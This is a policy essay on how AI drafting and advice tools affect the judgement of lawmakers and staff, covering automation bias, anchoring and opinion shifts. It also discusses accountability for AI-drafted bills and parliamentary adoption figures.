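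## Whether people keep their own judgement when AI advises them

A parliament can test whether its drafting tool favours the government's view, but the test won't show whether drafters notice and correct for any bias. Staff are nearly always free to reject what a tool proposes. Experiments on people working with AI give some idea of how well people use that freedom.

### Errors, anchors, opinions and lost skills

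The best-known threat to independent judgement is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Checking takes effort, and someone who has found a tool right thirty times learns that checking rarely finds a mistake. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) mentions a Turkish enforcement office that gave a model's rent calculation priority over undisputed documents.

Even an error-free draft can narrow what people consider. Psychologists call it anchoring when people start from a given figure or text and adjust it too little. If an AI system drafts the deposit bill with a cap of two months' rent, a committee may argue about six weeks or three months and never discuss replacing deposits with insurance.

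AI can also influence people's opinions. A writing assistant suggests arguments when writers would otherwise have to think of their own. Writers then judge whether each suggestion is acceptable rather than working out what they think, and they may come to believe what they have written.

The loss of skill is slower. Drafters who no longer search the statute book themselves may lose their sense of which older Acts a new clause is likely to affect. They could still reject the tool's answer, but they would have less and less knowledge to judge it by.

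A more accurate tool would reduce only the harm from errors that people accept. Its drafts would anchor people just as firmly, and they would have even less reason to practise checking.

### Judges and officials at work

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest of the recent trials, which randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in its use. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and a control group took only the general course. Judges trained to use the tool entered about 212 more prompts each than the control group, while those given the tool and the general course entered about 25 more. In a district with the median share of judges trained to use JudgeGPT, about 20%, the courts resolved 6.3% more cases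 a year. The rate of appeals did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

The trial provides good evidence about output but weaker evidence about judgement. It did not measure how many of JudgeGPT's errors the judges caught. An appeal requires a litigant who notices a mistake and can afford to pursue it, and it will take years to learn how many of the rulings higher courts overturn. Specific training moved judges away from open-ended legal questions and towards tasks such as improving and summarising text, which is the more useful finding for autonomy. Such training may protect judgement mainly by steering people towards output they can check, which is easier to arrange than constant vigilance.

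Officials don't accept everything an algorithm recommends. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments on public-sector decisions, as summarised on the website Human-AI Coevolution, participants overrode the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow its advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Something similar could happen in a party's research office, where an adviser who already distrusts landlords may be slow to check an AI summary that makes them look bad.

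Senior professionals make these mistakes too. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, two US federal judges had to withdraw rulings that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. The litigants found the errors after the judges issued the rulings.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on whether people and AI do better together than apart. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Combinations also tended to do well where people outperformed the AI and badly where the AI outperformed people. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the averages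 are weak evidence about current models. The poor results where the AI was stronger are still a warning, because people will more often be the weaker partner as models improve.

### Why counting reviewers is not enough

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the detection rate, meaning the share of errors that reviewers find. Staff use AI to draft 1,000 amendments, and 4% of them refer to the wrong section of an Act. After review,

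errors left = amendments × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

| Situation | Errors in the drafts | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% wrong, reviewers catch 80% | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 4% wrong, trust lowers detection to 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Improved tool with 2% wrong, detection stays at 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A person reads and approves every amendment in all three situations, so all three satisfy a rule that requires human review. But the improved tool with trusting reviewers leaves more errors than the original tool with careful reviewers. The improved tool's error rate would have to fall to 1.6% for both to leave the same number of errors.

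The office could also misread its own records. When reviewers catch 50% of errors instead of 80%, corrections drop from 32 to 20. A manager who sees only the number of corrections may conclude that the tool has improved and give reviewers less time.

Clerks could estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting 50 wrong references among the amendments, then removing any that reviewers missed. If reviewers found 25, the estimate would be about 50%, and the 20 genuine errors they corrected would imply a total of about 40. With 50 planted errors, the true share could plausibly be between 36% and 64%. The planted errors would also have to resemble the tool's own errors, including omissions, which are harder to spot than wrong references.

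Even in a careful trial, a high accuracy figure can hide weak detection of defective cases. In the study of Los Angeles debt cases by Worledge and colleagues, students had to check whether the creditor had proved the debtor's address. With the AI assistant, their accuracy on this requirement rose from 85% to 92%, but the share of defective cases they found fell from 68% to 63%. Accuracy could rise while detection fell because most of the cases were valid, so accuracy mainly reflected how rarely students rejected a valid case. On another requirement, the share of defective cases they found rose from 61% to 94%. Worledge and colleagues warn that these differences in detection rest on only one or two cases, so they illustrate the measurement problem but are weak evidence of whether the assistant helped.

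Institutions rarely ask what share of AI errors their reviewers catch. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines from AlgorithmWatch, observe that existing guidance often tells officials to check a chatbot's output without saying what the check should involve. Williams describes an American case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification, but a lawyer still filed documents with invented content. Williams also notes that a high approval rate at first review may mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. Part of Green's critique of human oversight is that having a reviewer does not guarantee effective review.

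### How a first draft sets the starting point

Anchoring affects legal professionals even when the anchor is plainly meaningless. In experiments by Englich and colleagues (2006), experienced legal professionals moved their sentencing decisions towards random numbers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that in one version the participants threw two dice to get the number themselves.

An AI draft is a different kind of anchor because it usually contains relevant information, so a drafter who keeps most of a competent draft may be acting sensibly. Small edits alone therefore do not show that people have stopped thinking. Researchers also need to know whether the draft matches what the drafter meant.

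For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political propositions. One of three AI models then wrote a version based on the writer's rating of the proposition, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the writer could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time, usually slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

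About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. When AI had helped, they judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they would not want this. A legislative assistant could likewise approve an explanatory note on the deposit bill that sounds like the member but commits the member to a harder position than intended.

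A follow-up with 669 writers included warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but the warnings did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it. The average distortion fell from 10.5 points when the model received only a numerical rating to 4.8 points when it received the writer's own paragraph with an instruction to rewrite it. An assistant would therefore do better to write a rough note and have AI revise it than to enter "supports the cap" and edit the result.

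Anchoring can also affect policy over many years. In George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026), an expert panel warned that staff may come to favour incremental changes over bold reforms because AI is good at refining what already exists. The worry is reasonable, though the panel does not present it as a measured effect. But parliaments relied heavily on old texts long before AI, and a member can ask a model for five radical alternatives in a minute.

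### Opinions built into the suggestions

The early evidence on opinions comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. More than 1,500 people took part, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph favouring the assistant's side. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

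Two further experiments appeared in the journal Science Advances in March 2026. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2,582 people took part across the two, and the attitudes they expressed after writing moved towards the AI assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, on issues such as the death penalty. People's attitudes shifted even when they had accepted none of the suggested text. Warnings before or after the writing made no difference, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

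In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and by analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. The assistant, which used a model based on GPT-3, typically offered a suggestion when someone paused for about two seconds, often while they were still deciding what to say. People stopped to read the suggestion, asked themselves whether they agreed, and then developed its idea. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

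These assistants were deliberately one-sided, and an off-the-shelf tool in a parliament would probably be less so. Participants also had little at stake in the topics. A member who has campaigned on housing for ten years is unlikely to change sides because of an autocomplete suggestion, but may have no view on how the deposit bill should treat houseboats. Most clauses are like the houseboat one, and on these a member could easily adopt the position of the first argument they read.

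Warnings may work better against factual errors than against opinions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested whether people who had classified images of tissue samples with an AI system's advice would keep making its mistake once the advice stopped. The system was always wrong about one type of sample. Warnings about AI error reduced the bias people took over from it. A possible reason is that people who distrust the advice can look at the sample again, while writers have no similar way to check which of their opinions came from the software.

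### Reading bills with an AI companion

Most of this research concerns writing, but in *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observed people reading legislation with AI. Their system answers questions about a bill, with numbered citations that open the relevant passage. It can also analyse the bill from different viewpoints, such as those of a policymaker, a civilian or a philosopher. The 24 participants, all aged 18 to 24, worked with an enacted New York law on AI in hiring and a proposed North Carolina law on health chatbots. They read each text for three minutes without the AI, explored it with the AI for nine, and then answered questions about it with the AI hidden.

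Most participants preferred having the different viewpoints, which saved them time finding the issues themselves. But one said that working without the viewpoints "allowed me as a human to think a little bit more", and another worried that ready-made categories could restrict thinking. A third was confident that they had still thought independently: "I felt like I was the one who was making my own thoughts."

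That confidence is weak evidence, since the people in Bhat and colleagues' study also felt in control. One AI-Voyager participant clicked on a suggested question about the chatbot bill's 60-day rule for keeping data, and later proposed a clarification on that point. The clarification was good, and a colleague might have prompted it too, but the software's suggestion had helped determine the subject. Another participant said that anyone with a real part in the decision would want to choose questions more deliberately.

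Gaikwad and colleagues also found that answers to "What is this bill about?" were almost identical across sessions, so everyone started from much the same account of each bill. In a committee, members would share that starting point and its omissions.

The study was small and had no group that worked without AI throughout, so it cannot show how much independence people lost. It is mainly useful for showing where AI might affect people's judgement, since participants regarded their conclusions as their own while the software influenced what they thought about.

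### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they are meant to give people grounds to disagree with a system. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on incorrect advice when it came with free-form explanations, or with highlighting of the inputs that influenced the AI. This can happen whether or not the explanation accurately reflects how the AI reached its answer. For example, a busy drafter who reads a fluent paragraph on why a clause is consistent with existing law may stop checking for conflicts.

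Worledge and colleagues cite other research which found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they helped people check the answer against evidence. Their own assistant followed this principle by quoting the court file, but their trial did not include a version without quotations, so it did not measure how much the quotations contributed. They also describe an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which highlighting the important parts of a legal complaint cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

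Making sources easy to check doesn't ensure that people check them. AI-Voyager's citations were one click away, but participants mostly took their presence as a sign that the answer was sound. One praised them as a way to verify the sources and then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." Gaikwad and colleagues recommend putting the source text next to every statement that relies on it, and having readers check an important provision before drafting begins. For the deposit bill, the screen could show section 12 next to the statement that clause 3 conflicts with it, so the drafter would see the source without having to open it.

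### Deciding before seeing the answer

A more demanding safeguard makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the advice and one that made them ask for it. The 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately, but did not remove it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

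Later evidence shows that people give up a prior judgement fairly easily. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never where it matched. Every participant answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the result does not show how many would have followed the AI if they had not answered first. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also wrote their own paragraph before they saw the AI's version, and most still preferred the AI's.

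People may be right to change their minds after seeing the AI's answer, since the AI may be correct. Deciding before seeing that answer has the practical advantage of leaving a record. If a drafter notes that clause 3 probably conflicts with section 12 and then approves the opposite answer, a supervisor can ask what changed. Without the note, the supervisor would not know that the drafter had ever disagreed.

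The safeguard takes time, so no office could use it for all 1,000 amendments. Drafters could use it for contested clauses and a random sample of the rest. Before opening the AI's draft of a longer text, they could list the issues they expect to find in it, which would help them notice what it leaves out.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

Claims about lost skills rest more on argument than on measurement. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* asserts that habitually delegating routine tasks erodes legal reasoning. AI Watch (2026), a European Commission service, reports the same worry among public servants, based on 31 interviews in eight administrations. Bhat and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote with a language model. This shows that they were less engaged in the task, but it does not show that they had become worse at writing.

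Law students in the 2026 Minnesota trial who had used AI to bring together legal materials did better on a later task without AI than those who had not. This is evidence that using AI does not always make people less capable. But the trial tested students shortly after they used AI, and skills fade over months or years.

The risk probably differs between experienced and new staff. An experienced drafter who lets AI search for cross-references may lose the skill of finding them, though occasional practice may preserve it. A new drafter who has never done the search may not acquire the skill. Twice a year, an office could give staff a few clauses to check without AI and compare the results over time to see whether their skills are changing. It would need to start before adopting the tool to have a baseline.

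### From students and volunteers to professionals

Online experiments with laypeople may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to take care over tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The four that showed no bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. This is more encouraging for drafting lawyers who check clauses in their own field than for a young researcher summarising a tax bill for the first time.

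The sentencing experiments show that expertise does not remove every influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, lists anchoring, confirmation bias and hindsight bias among the tendencies researchers have found in judges and jurors. Professional judgement without AI is therefore also an imperfect standard, and advice from a well-tested tool might correct some of these tendencies.

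Experience with a tool's failures may matter as much as legal experience. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had encountered invented citations reported checking AI output more often. They may have found the fake citations because they were already careful, and people tend to overstate how much they check. Still, a parliament could show new staff real errors made by its own tool. Questions about recent changes in the law would be a good source of examples, since the models in the same study gave wrong answers to them with high confidence up to 31.7% of the time.

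Working conditions can affect how well people catch errors more than training does. The Los Angeles court had approved all 92 requests in one of Worledge and colleagues' samples, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. Law students working without AI, most of them new to the task, rejected 73% of the claims with defects of this kind. The students had a checklist, which the court's lawyers lacked, and up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as those lawyers usually spend. A parliament that wants to know how well its drafters check AI output should therefore test them on their own bills, under the deadlines they face in the last week of a session.

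## Who answers for an AI-assisted text

Suppose a drafter approves an AI-written clause that cites a repealed Act, and the chamber passes it. According to the conclusions of a conference of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, public authorities and ultimately elected representatives are fully responsible for decisions made with AI support. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that can question the people responsible, and a real prospect that they will face consequences. In several recent incidents in legislatures, one or both were missing.

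### AI-drafted bills at the US House of Representatives

Lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' proposals into bills. In August 2026, Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, and reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation. Four staffers involved in drafting said this was becoming routine.

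The claim that attracted the most attention was that the office spends more time fixing AI-drafted bills than it would need to write them from scratch. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) attributes this claim to one person, whom Politico did not name and who has advised the office on the technology. But the article's own headline states the claim as fact, and Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* credits it to Politico's sources in general.

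The adviser may be right, because a lawyer who receives a finished draft instead of instructions has to work out which parts the member wants and which parts the software added. But this is only an impression, and the office would find it hard to collect timings while drafts arrive without a label.

Wade Ballou, who headed the office for almost ten years until 2024, said that AI can't determine whether money should be given as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The choice affects who benefits. A $1,000 deduction lowers taxable income, so it saves $100 for someone taxed at 10% and $350 for someone taxed at 35%. A $1,000 credit comes off the tax bill and is worth the same to both, as long as they owe that much. A grant can also reach people who owe nothing. A drafter who is unsure asks the member. A chatbot can ask too, but if a staffer requests a finished bill, it may pick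 one of the options, which makes a political decision look like a technical one.

Other mistakes are just as easy to overlook. Engadget reports that AI drafts sometimes define "state" to cover only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from federal programmes. A lawyer who had worked with the office said AI drafts cited earlier statutes incorrectly.

The member whose name is on the bill is responsible for such mistakes. The office's lawyers examine the draft first, but they are not a forum in Bovens's sense. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, calls the people they draft for "clients". The lawyers can ask a client what a clause is for and correct it, but their job is to help members, not to punish them. If they do it well, a sound bill goes out under the member's name, and no colleague or voter learns what the first draft looked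 like.

Some drafts may get less scrutiny. In 2025, Burke told a House subcommittee that the office had set up its first "formatting only" track, for clients who have their own text and do not want legal review. Burke says this reserves legal expertise for the clients who want it, which is sensible in an overloaded office. But an AI-drafted bill on this track would come out in the House's usual format even though none of the office's lawyers had checked the law in it.

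### A workload that was growing before ChatGPT

News reports on AI-drafted bills also quote Burke's March 2026 testimony on the office's workload, and readers could easily mistake its figures for a measure of what AI has done. In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), the office prepared 30,494 bills, almost three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced. It also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46% more than in the 114th.

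These counts do not separate AI-drafted texts from others, and Burke had already given the same figures in April 2025. The number of bills introduced in the House rose with each Congress, from 6,536 in the 114th to 9,709 in the 117th, which ended about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Almost four fifths of the increase between the 114th and 118th Congresses therefore came before chatbots could have had much effect.

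Later figures are more suggestive. In the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, in early 2025, the office received 5,623 requests for legislation, up 72% from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. The number of bills introduced rose by only 39%. Requests might have grown faster than bills because AI made requests easier to write, or because members were exploring more ideas than they meant to pursue. Burke's 2025 testimony does not attribute the rise to AI.

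The office's attorneys have also become less experienced on average. Stan reports that, according to the March 2026 testimony, the office had 78 attorneys, 58% of whom had served for less than ten years. Ballou (2024) had already told Congress that the number of attorneys had grown by 24% while their average experience had fallen by almost the same percentage.

The drop in average experience exaggerates the loss, because every new recruit lowers the average. Burke's 2025 table lists 47 attorneys with an average of 15.5 years in 2018, and 73 with an average of 12.1 years in April 2025. The office's total experience therefore grew from about 729 years to about 883. But the percentages in the testimony imply that the number of veterans with 30 or more years of service fell from about nine to about seven.

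This matters for AI-drafted bills because veterans are the most likely to spot subtle errors, such as one in the definition of "state". The same specialists also train the newcomers in their field, which Burke calls a "training bottleneck", and repairing drafts leaves them less time to teach.

Members' own staff also lose a chance to learn about the legislation. Burke says the office teaches them to understand and explain legislation mainly through joint drafting sessions, which its workload already limits. Politico's sources said that staffers who draft with AI are not forced to "learn the issue as deeply". A member whose staff cannot explain a bill will find the bill harder to defend, even if counsel has removed every mistake. TaxProf Blog describes the AI drafts as part of a decades-long erosion of Congress's ability to make policy through its own institutions, and Burke's figures fit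 that account better than an explanation based on chatbots alone.

### Two days of legal work in the European Parliament

At the November 2026 event where Roberta Metsola warned members about AI, the European Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, said an AI tool had misinformed a member on a point of law. Parliament's lawyers spent two days showing that the answer was wrong, as Stanciuc reports. Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA* identifies the tool as ChatGPT.

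The member probably spent a few minutes on the question. Disproving the answer can take far longer, because a lawyer checking a claim that EU law allows something may have to read several directives and the court judgments on each. If one in ten of the Parliament's 720 members brought its lawyers an answer like this once a month, and each answer took two working days to check, the lawyers would spend 144 working days a month on them, which is full-time work for about seven people.

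Real use of AI is unlikely to be this one-sided. Members who get a correct answer from a chatbot may not need to ask the lawyers, and those cases go unreported. A lobbyist's bad memo can also take up two days of the lawyers' time. But a chatbot can supply a new legal theory whenever a member asks for one, faster than a lobbyist can write a memo.

The reports give no number for the AI-written amendments that cite non-existent laws, and Le Monde Informatique words the claim cautiously. These errors are easier to detect, since anyone can look for the law in an official database. An amendment also has to get through a committee, where other members can ask its author about the missing law and reject the text. The author may then lose some standing with colleagues.

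The member who took ChatGPT's advice seems to have lost less. Neither report names the member, so voters do not know whom to question, and the lawyers who did the extra work serve members and do not judge them. Metsola called for openness about the use of AI on the grounds that lawmakers answer to their voters. Yet the Parliament's staff, whom voters cannot remove, currently have to label AI-assisted work, while its members do not.

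### An ordinance from a 49-word prompt

In late November 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councilman in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire ordinance that the 35-member council had already adopted. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026), Rosário typed a 49-word prompt and within seconds received a full draft with justifications. He kept its origin secret because he was sure the proposal would otherwise never have come to a vote. He said it would be unfair to the population to risk losing it "simply because it was written by artificial intelligence".

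Rosário has a point, since an ordinance is no worse for having come from a chatbot. But his silence kept the council from rejecting the text unread and also from checking it more carefully, as it might have done had it known. The other councillors could question him about what the ordinance would do, but they did not know they had a reason to ask whether anyone had thought about its wording. They found out only because Rosário chose to tell them, and by then they could stop the ordinance only by repealing it.

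Earlier in 2023, the Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold had taken the opposite course with a bill to regulate AI models, including ChatGPT. He disclosed in Section 3 that ChatGPT had helped to draft the bill, and attributed any errors to "its human authors". A committee heard the bill in July 2023 and merged it into a new bill at the end of the year, which had still not come to a vote when Rabanos and Spaić wrote. The delay does not prove Rosário's fear right, because bills stall for many reasons. Section 3 added little accountability, because it names no individual and a sponsor has to answer for a bill with or without such a sentence.

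### Whose text it is after the vote

Rabanos and Spaić ask whether AI can be a "legal author". Much legal philosophy treats law as an artefact, something people make intentionally and for a purpose. In Joseph Raz's influential account, an authority creates law only through an act that expresses its intention to create that law. Rabanos and Spaić argue that language models produce legal texts without having intentions. They take this as support for the view that law can exist, and people can interpret it, even if no intention lay behind its creation.

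The Porto Alegre case supports a narrower conclusion. ChatGPT supplied the words, but they became law because the council voted for them, and the councillors who voted yes presumably intended that. Rabanos and Spaić themselves distinguish the intention to make a text count as law from the intention to use it to bring about certain behaviour. The council had the first intention and probably the second. Perhaps nobody intended each choice of word, but that is also common when a legislator adopts a lobbyist's draft.

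Rabanos and Spaić also point out that authority in law always depends on a legal norm, which determines who holds the power and what procedure they must follow. According to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, no regulation requires a human to draft legislative text. A valid vote therefore makes the text the legislature's own, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

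This does not tell a court what an unclear provision means. Raz thinks that anyone interpreting legislation must look for the lawmaker's intention. Stanley Fish, a literary critic who turned to legal philosophy, goes further and holds that nobody can find meaning in marks on a page without assuming that someone made them for a purpose. A parliament has no single mind, and Rabanos and Spaić note that people identify such a body's intention by the procedure it followed, not by a mental state. Judges who want to know more than they can learn from the procedure often turn to explanatory notes, committee reports and debates.

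AI can make these documents worse evidence. Suppose the deposit bill keeps a higher limit for furnished flats, and a court has to decide whether a flat with only a cooker and a wardrobe counts as furnished. The explanatory note says that it does. If a drafter wrote this after asking the minister, it shows what the bill's sponsor wanted. But if a chatbot added it and nobody discussed it, it shows only what explanatory notes tend to contain, and the court can't tell from the note which of these happened. Rosário's ordinance had this problem from the start, because the same prompt produced both its text and the reasons for it.

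One reply is that members who vote with the note in front of them adopt it, wherever it came from. This is plausible for a page that members have read, but much less so for a 200-page annex. Another reply is that some judges refuse to use such documents and rely on the enacted words, so little changes for them. Both replies address what the law means, but not whether anyone can defend the law. A legislature can pass a valid provision that none of its members can explain, and a committee or voter who later asks about it will get a poor answer.

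### Why a court can punish the person who signs

Courts have dealt with invented citations much more directly. *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* (Paykin, 2026) retells the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*. A New York personal injury lawyer asked ChatGPT for authorities to support a client's case and cited six decisions that did not exist. When neither the other side nor the court could find them, the lawyer filed the supposed text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 sanction on the lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send letters to the real judges to whom the false opinions were attributed.

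Litigation makes this kind of accountability unusually easy. Opposing lawyers have a professional incentive to look for false citations because exposing one helps their side. A lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries into the law, so the court does not have to establish who typed the prompt. The judge also has authority over everyone who appears in the case.

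Judges can make the same mistake with milder consequences. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had used AI to prepare, after litigants found invented quotations in the rulings. The judges had to answer for their staff's work because a ruling carries the judge's name. A judge can correct such an error by issuing a new order, whereas a parliament that finds a false citation in an Act has to pass another Act.

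No court has similar power over a member of parliament. Most democracies protect members from legal action over how they vote and what they say in the chamber, so that governments and wealthy opponents cannot use the courts to intimidate them. A judge who could fine members for careless amendments might also be tempted to fine them for unwelcome ones. Courts can strike down a law or read it narrowly, but this corrects the text without penalising anyone who voted for it.

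A member therefore answers mainly to colleagues and voters. Colleagues can question the author of a text, refuse to support it and vote it down, but they have to notice the problem first. The US defence bill for 2025 attracted more than 1,387 amendments, according to Burke. A member who spent five minutes on each would need over 115 hours, and no opposing lawyer checks the citations. Voters judge years of work with a single vote. Few will remember a false reference in a failed amendment, and they are much better placed to judge whether capping deposits was a good idea.

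Publicity can hold a legislator to account faster than an election. The office of US representative Anna Paulina Luna published a summary of an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that still contained a timestamp and a line introducing Claude's reply. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* states that a staffer reportedly used Claude to prepare the summary. AInauten's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment* reports that, after screenshots spread, Luna replied that staff had used AI only to check the summary's spelling and that her office drafts no legislation with it. Having to explain the text in public is a form of accountability, but nobody outside the office could test her explanation.

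### What disclosure would change

If Rosário had been required to disclose before the vote that he used ChatGPT, the other councillors could have decided how closely to check the ordinance. Labelling AI-drafted bills would also let the House's lawyers compare the time they spend on those bills with the time they spend on others, which would replace an anonymous estimate with a measured figure.

Labelling Luna's amendment "AI-assisted" would not have resolved the dispute about it, because the label covers anything from a spelling check to a complete draft. A provenance record, which logs the sources, model, prompts and human edits behind a text, could have resolved it if the office had kept one and been willing to show it. Members also need to know which tools their institution uses. Transformer reports that the company FiscalNote, whose PolicyNote system helps draft legislation, has not disclosed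 which public bodies use the system.

Disclosure relies on the honesty of people who may lose by it. Rosário expected his proposal to fail if it carried a label, and a member who expects the same has a reason to keep quiet. Once AI use is routine, labels may also become too common to be useful. If nearly every draft carries one, reviewers can no longer use it to decide which drafts to read closely. A statement of what the software did and who checked the citations would stay useful for longer.

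Disclosure does least to reduce the time spent checking. Suppose a staffer needs six hours to research a proposal and write instructions, and counsel needs ten to draft the bill. With a chatbot, the staffer sends a complete draft after one hour, and counsel needs thirteen to repair it, whether or not the staffer discloses that AI wrote it. The total falls from sixteen hours to fourteen, but counsel's share grows by three, so the same number of lawyers can handle 23% fewer bills. The member's office saves five hours either way and has every reason to continue.

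The lawyers need a way to send some of the work back to the offices that submit drafts. The European Parliament's planned rules include a duty to check all work before it goes out, but an office has little reason to check a draft thoroughly if it can pass it to counsel without consequence. Counsel could use software to look up every citation in each incoming draft and return any draft with a citation the software cannot find. The returned draft would lose its place in the queue. This is a small penalty, and it would fall hardest on members with few staff. The software would also miss a deduction that should have been a credit, so a lawyer would still have to ask the member which people are supposed to get the money.

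## Whether safeguards make people accept AI

Safeguards such as labelling drafts and checking citations take time, and their supporters often promise that people will accept AI in return. Calling transparency, explainability and autonomy preconditions of acceptance is a stronger claim. It predicts that people will reject AI in lawmaking without them, which is a separate question from whether they should. Acceptance also takes a different form for each group. A parliament accepts a tool by paying for it and building it into its procedures, while members and staff accept it by relying on it in their work. Citizens have no say over the tools and can only accept or reject the laws AI helped write and the representatives it assisted.

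### What it means that 88% of parliaments use AI

If 88% of parliaments already use AI, as the IPU's preliminary figure for 2026 suggests, few seem to be waiting for safeguards. But the figure may include parliaments that have no AI system of their own. It comes from the *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025), which has separate lines for use by the institution, ad hoc use by members and ad hoc use by staff. When the IPU released the figure, it did not explain how it had combined the three answers. The IT department often fills in the form, so a parliament may be counted because someone in IT knows that members use ChatGPT.

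The IPU's final report, launched in November 2026, covers 118 chambers in 89 countries, according to the political scientist Beatriz Rey in *Governance, Data, Technology* (2026). The previous edition covered 115 parliaments or chambers in 86 countries, according to BGIPU's *IPU releases World e-Parliament Report 2024 with cybersecurity a top priority*. Only about half of the IPU's member countries took part in the 2026 survey. The form takes five to ten hours to complete, which probably discourages parliaments with few IT staff. If only half of the parliaments that did not take part used AI, the worldwide share would be just under 70%.

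Most of this use also seems to be at an early stage. The IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) reports that, in a poll at a November 2025 conference on AI and parliaments in Kuala Lumpur, no participant claimed to have reached an advanced stage.

Officials from 23 parliaments met in Rome in May 2026, and their most consistent message, according to the IPU's summary, was that the gap between AI adoption and governance is widening. Much of the use was informal and undeclared, and the least digitally mature parliaments had almost no structures for governing AI. Parliaments that started early have had to revise their plans. In *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, Davies (2026) returned to a six-point plan that she had presented to other parliamentary officials only three years before. Rey quotes the acknowledgement in the IPU's final report that accountability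 "remains largely unaddressed", and adds that the report mostly makes staff responsible for AI and does not discuss whether elected members should answer for it.

The prediction therefore fails when acceptance is measured by use. Its defenders could reply that tolerating chatbots is not the same as accepting AI for important work. The IPU also asked which tools each parliament has in production, from meeting schedulers to help with drafting bills, and it plans to publish the answers as open data. If safeguards matter for acceptance, parliaments with a formal AI policy should be more likely to use drafting tools, and the difference should be smaller for schedulers. This pattern would still be weak evidence, because rich parliaments can afford both policies and tools.

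The survey is less useful on explainability. The IPU asked what limits AI in each parliament and offered a list of answers, including a lack of skills or money, unclear governance, old computer systems and resistance from staff. Explainability was not on the list, so a parliament that had held back because nobody could explain a tool's output would have had to write this under "other". The officials in Rome ranked capacity first among the barriers and funding second.

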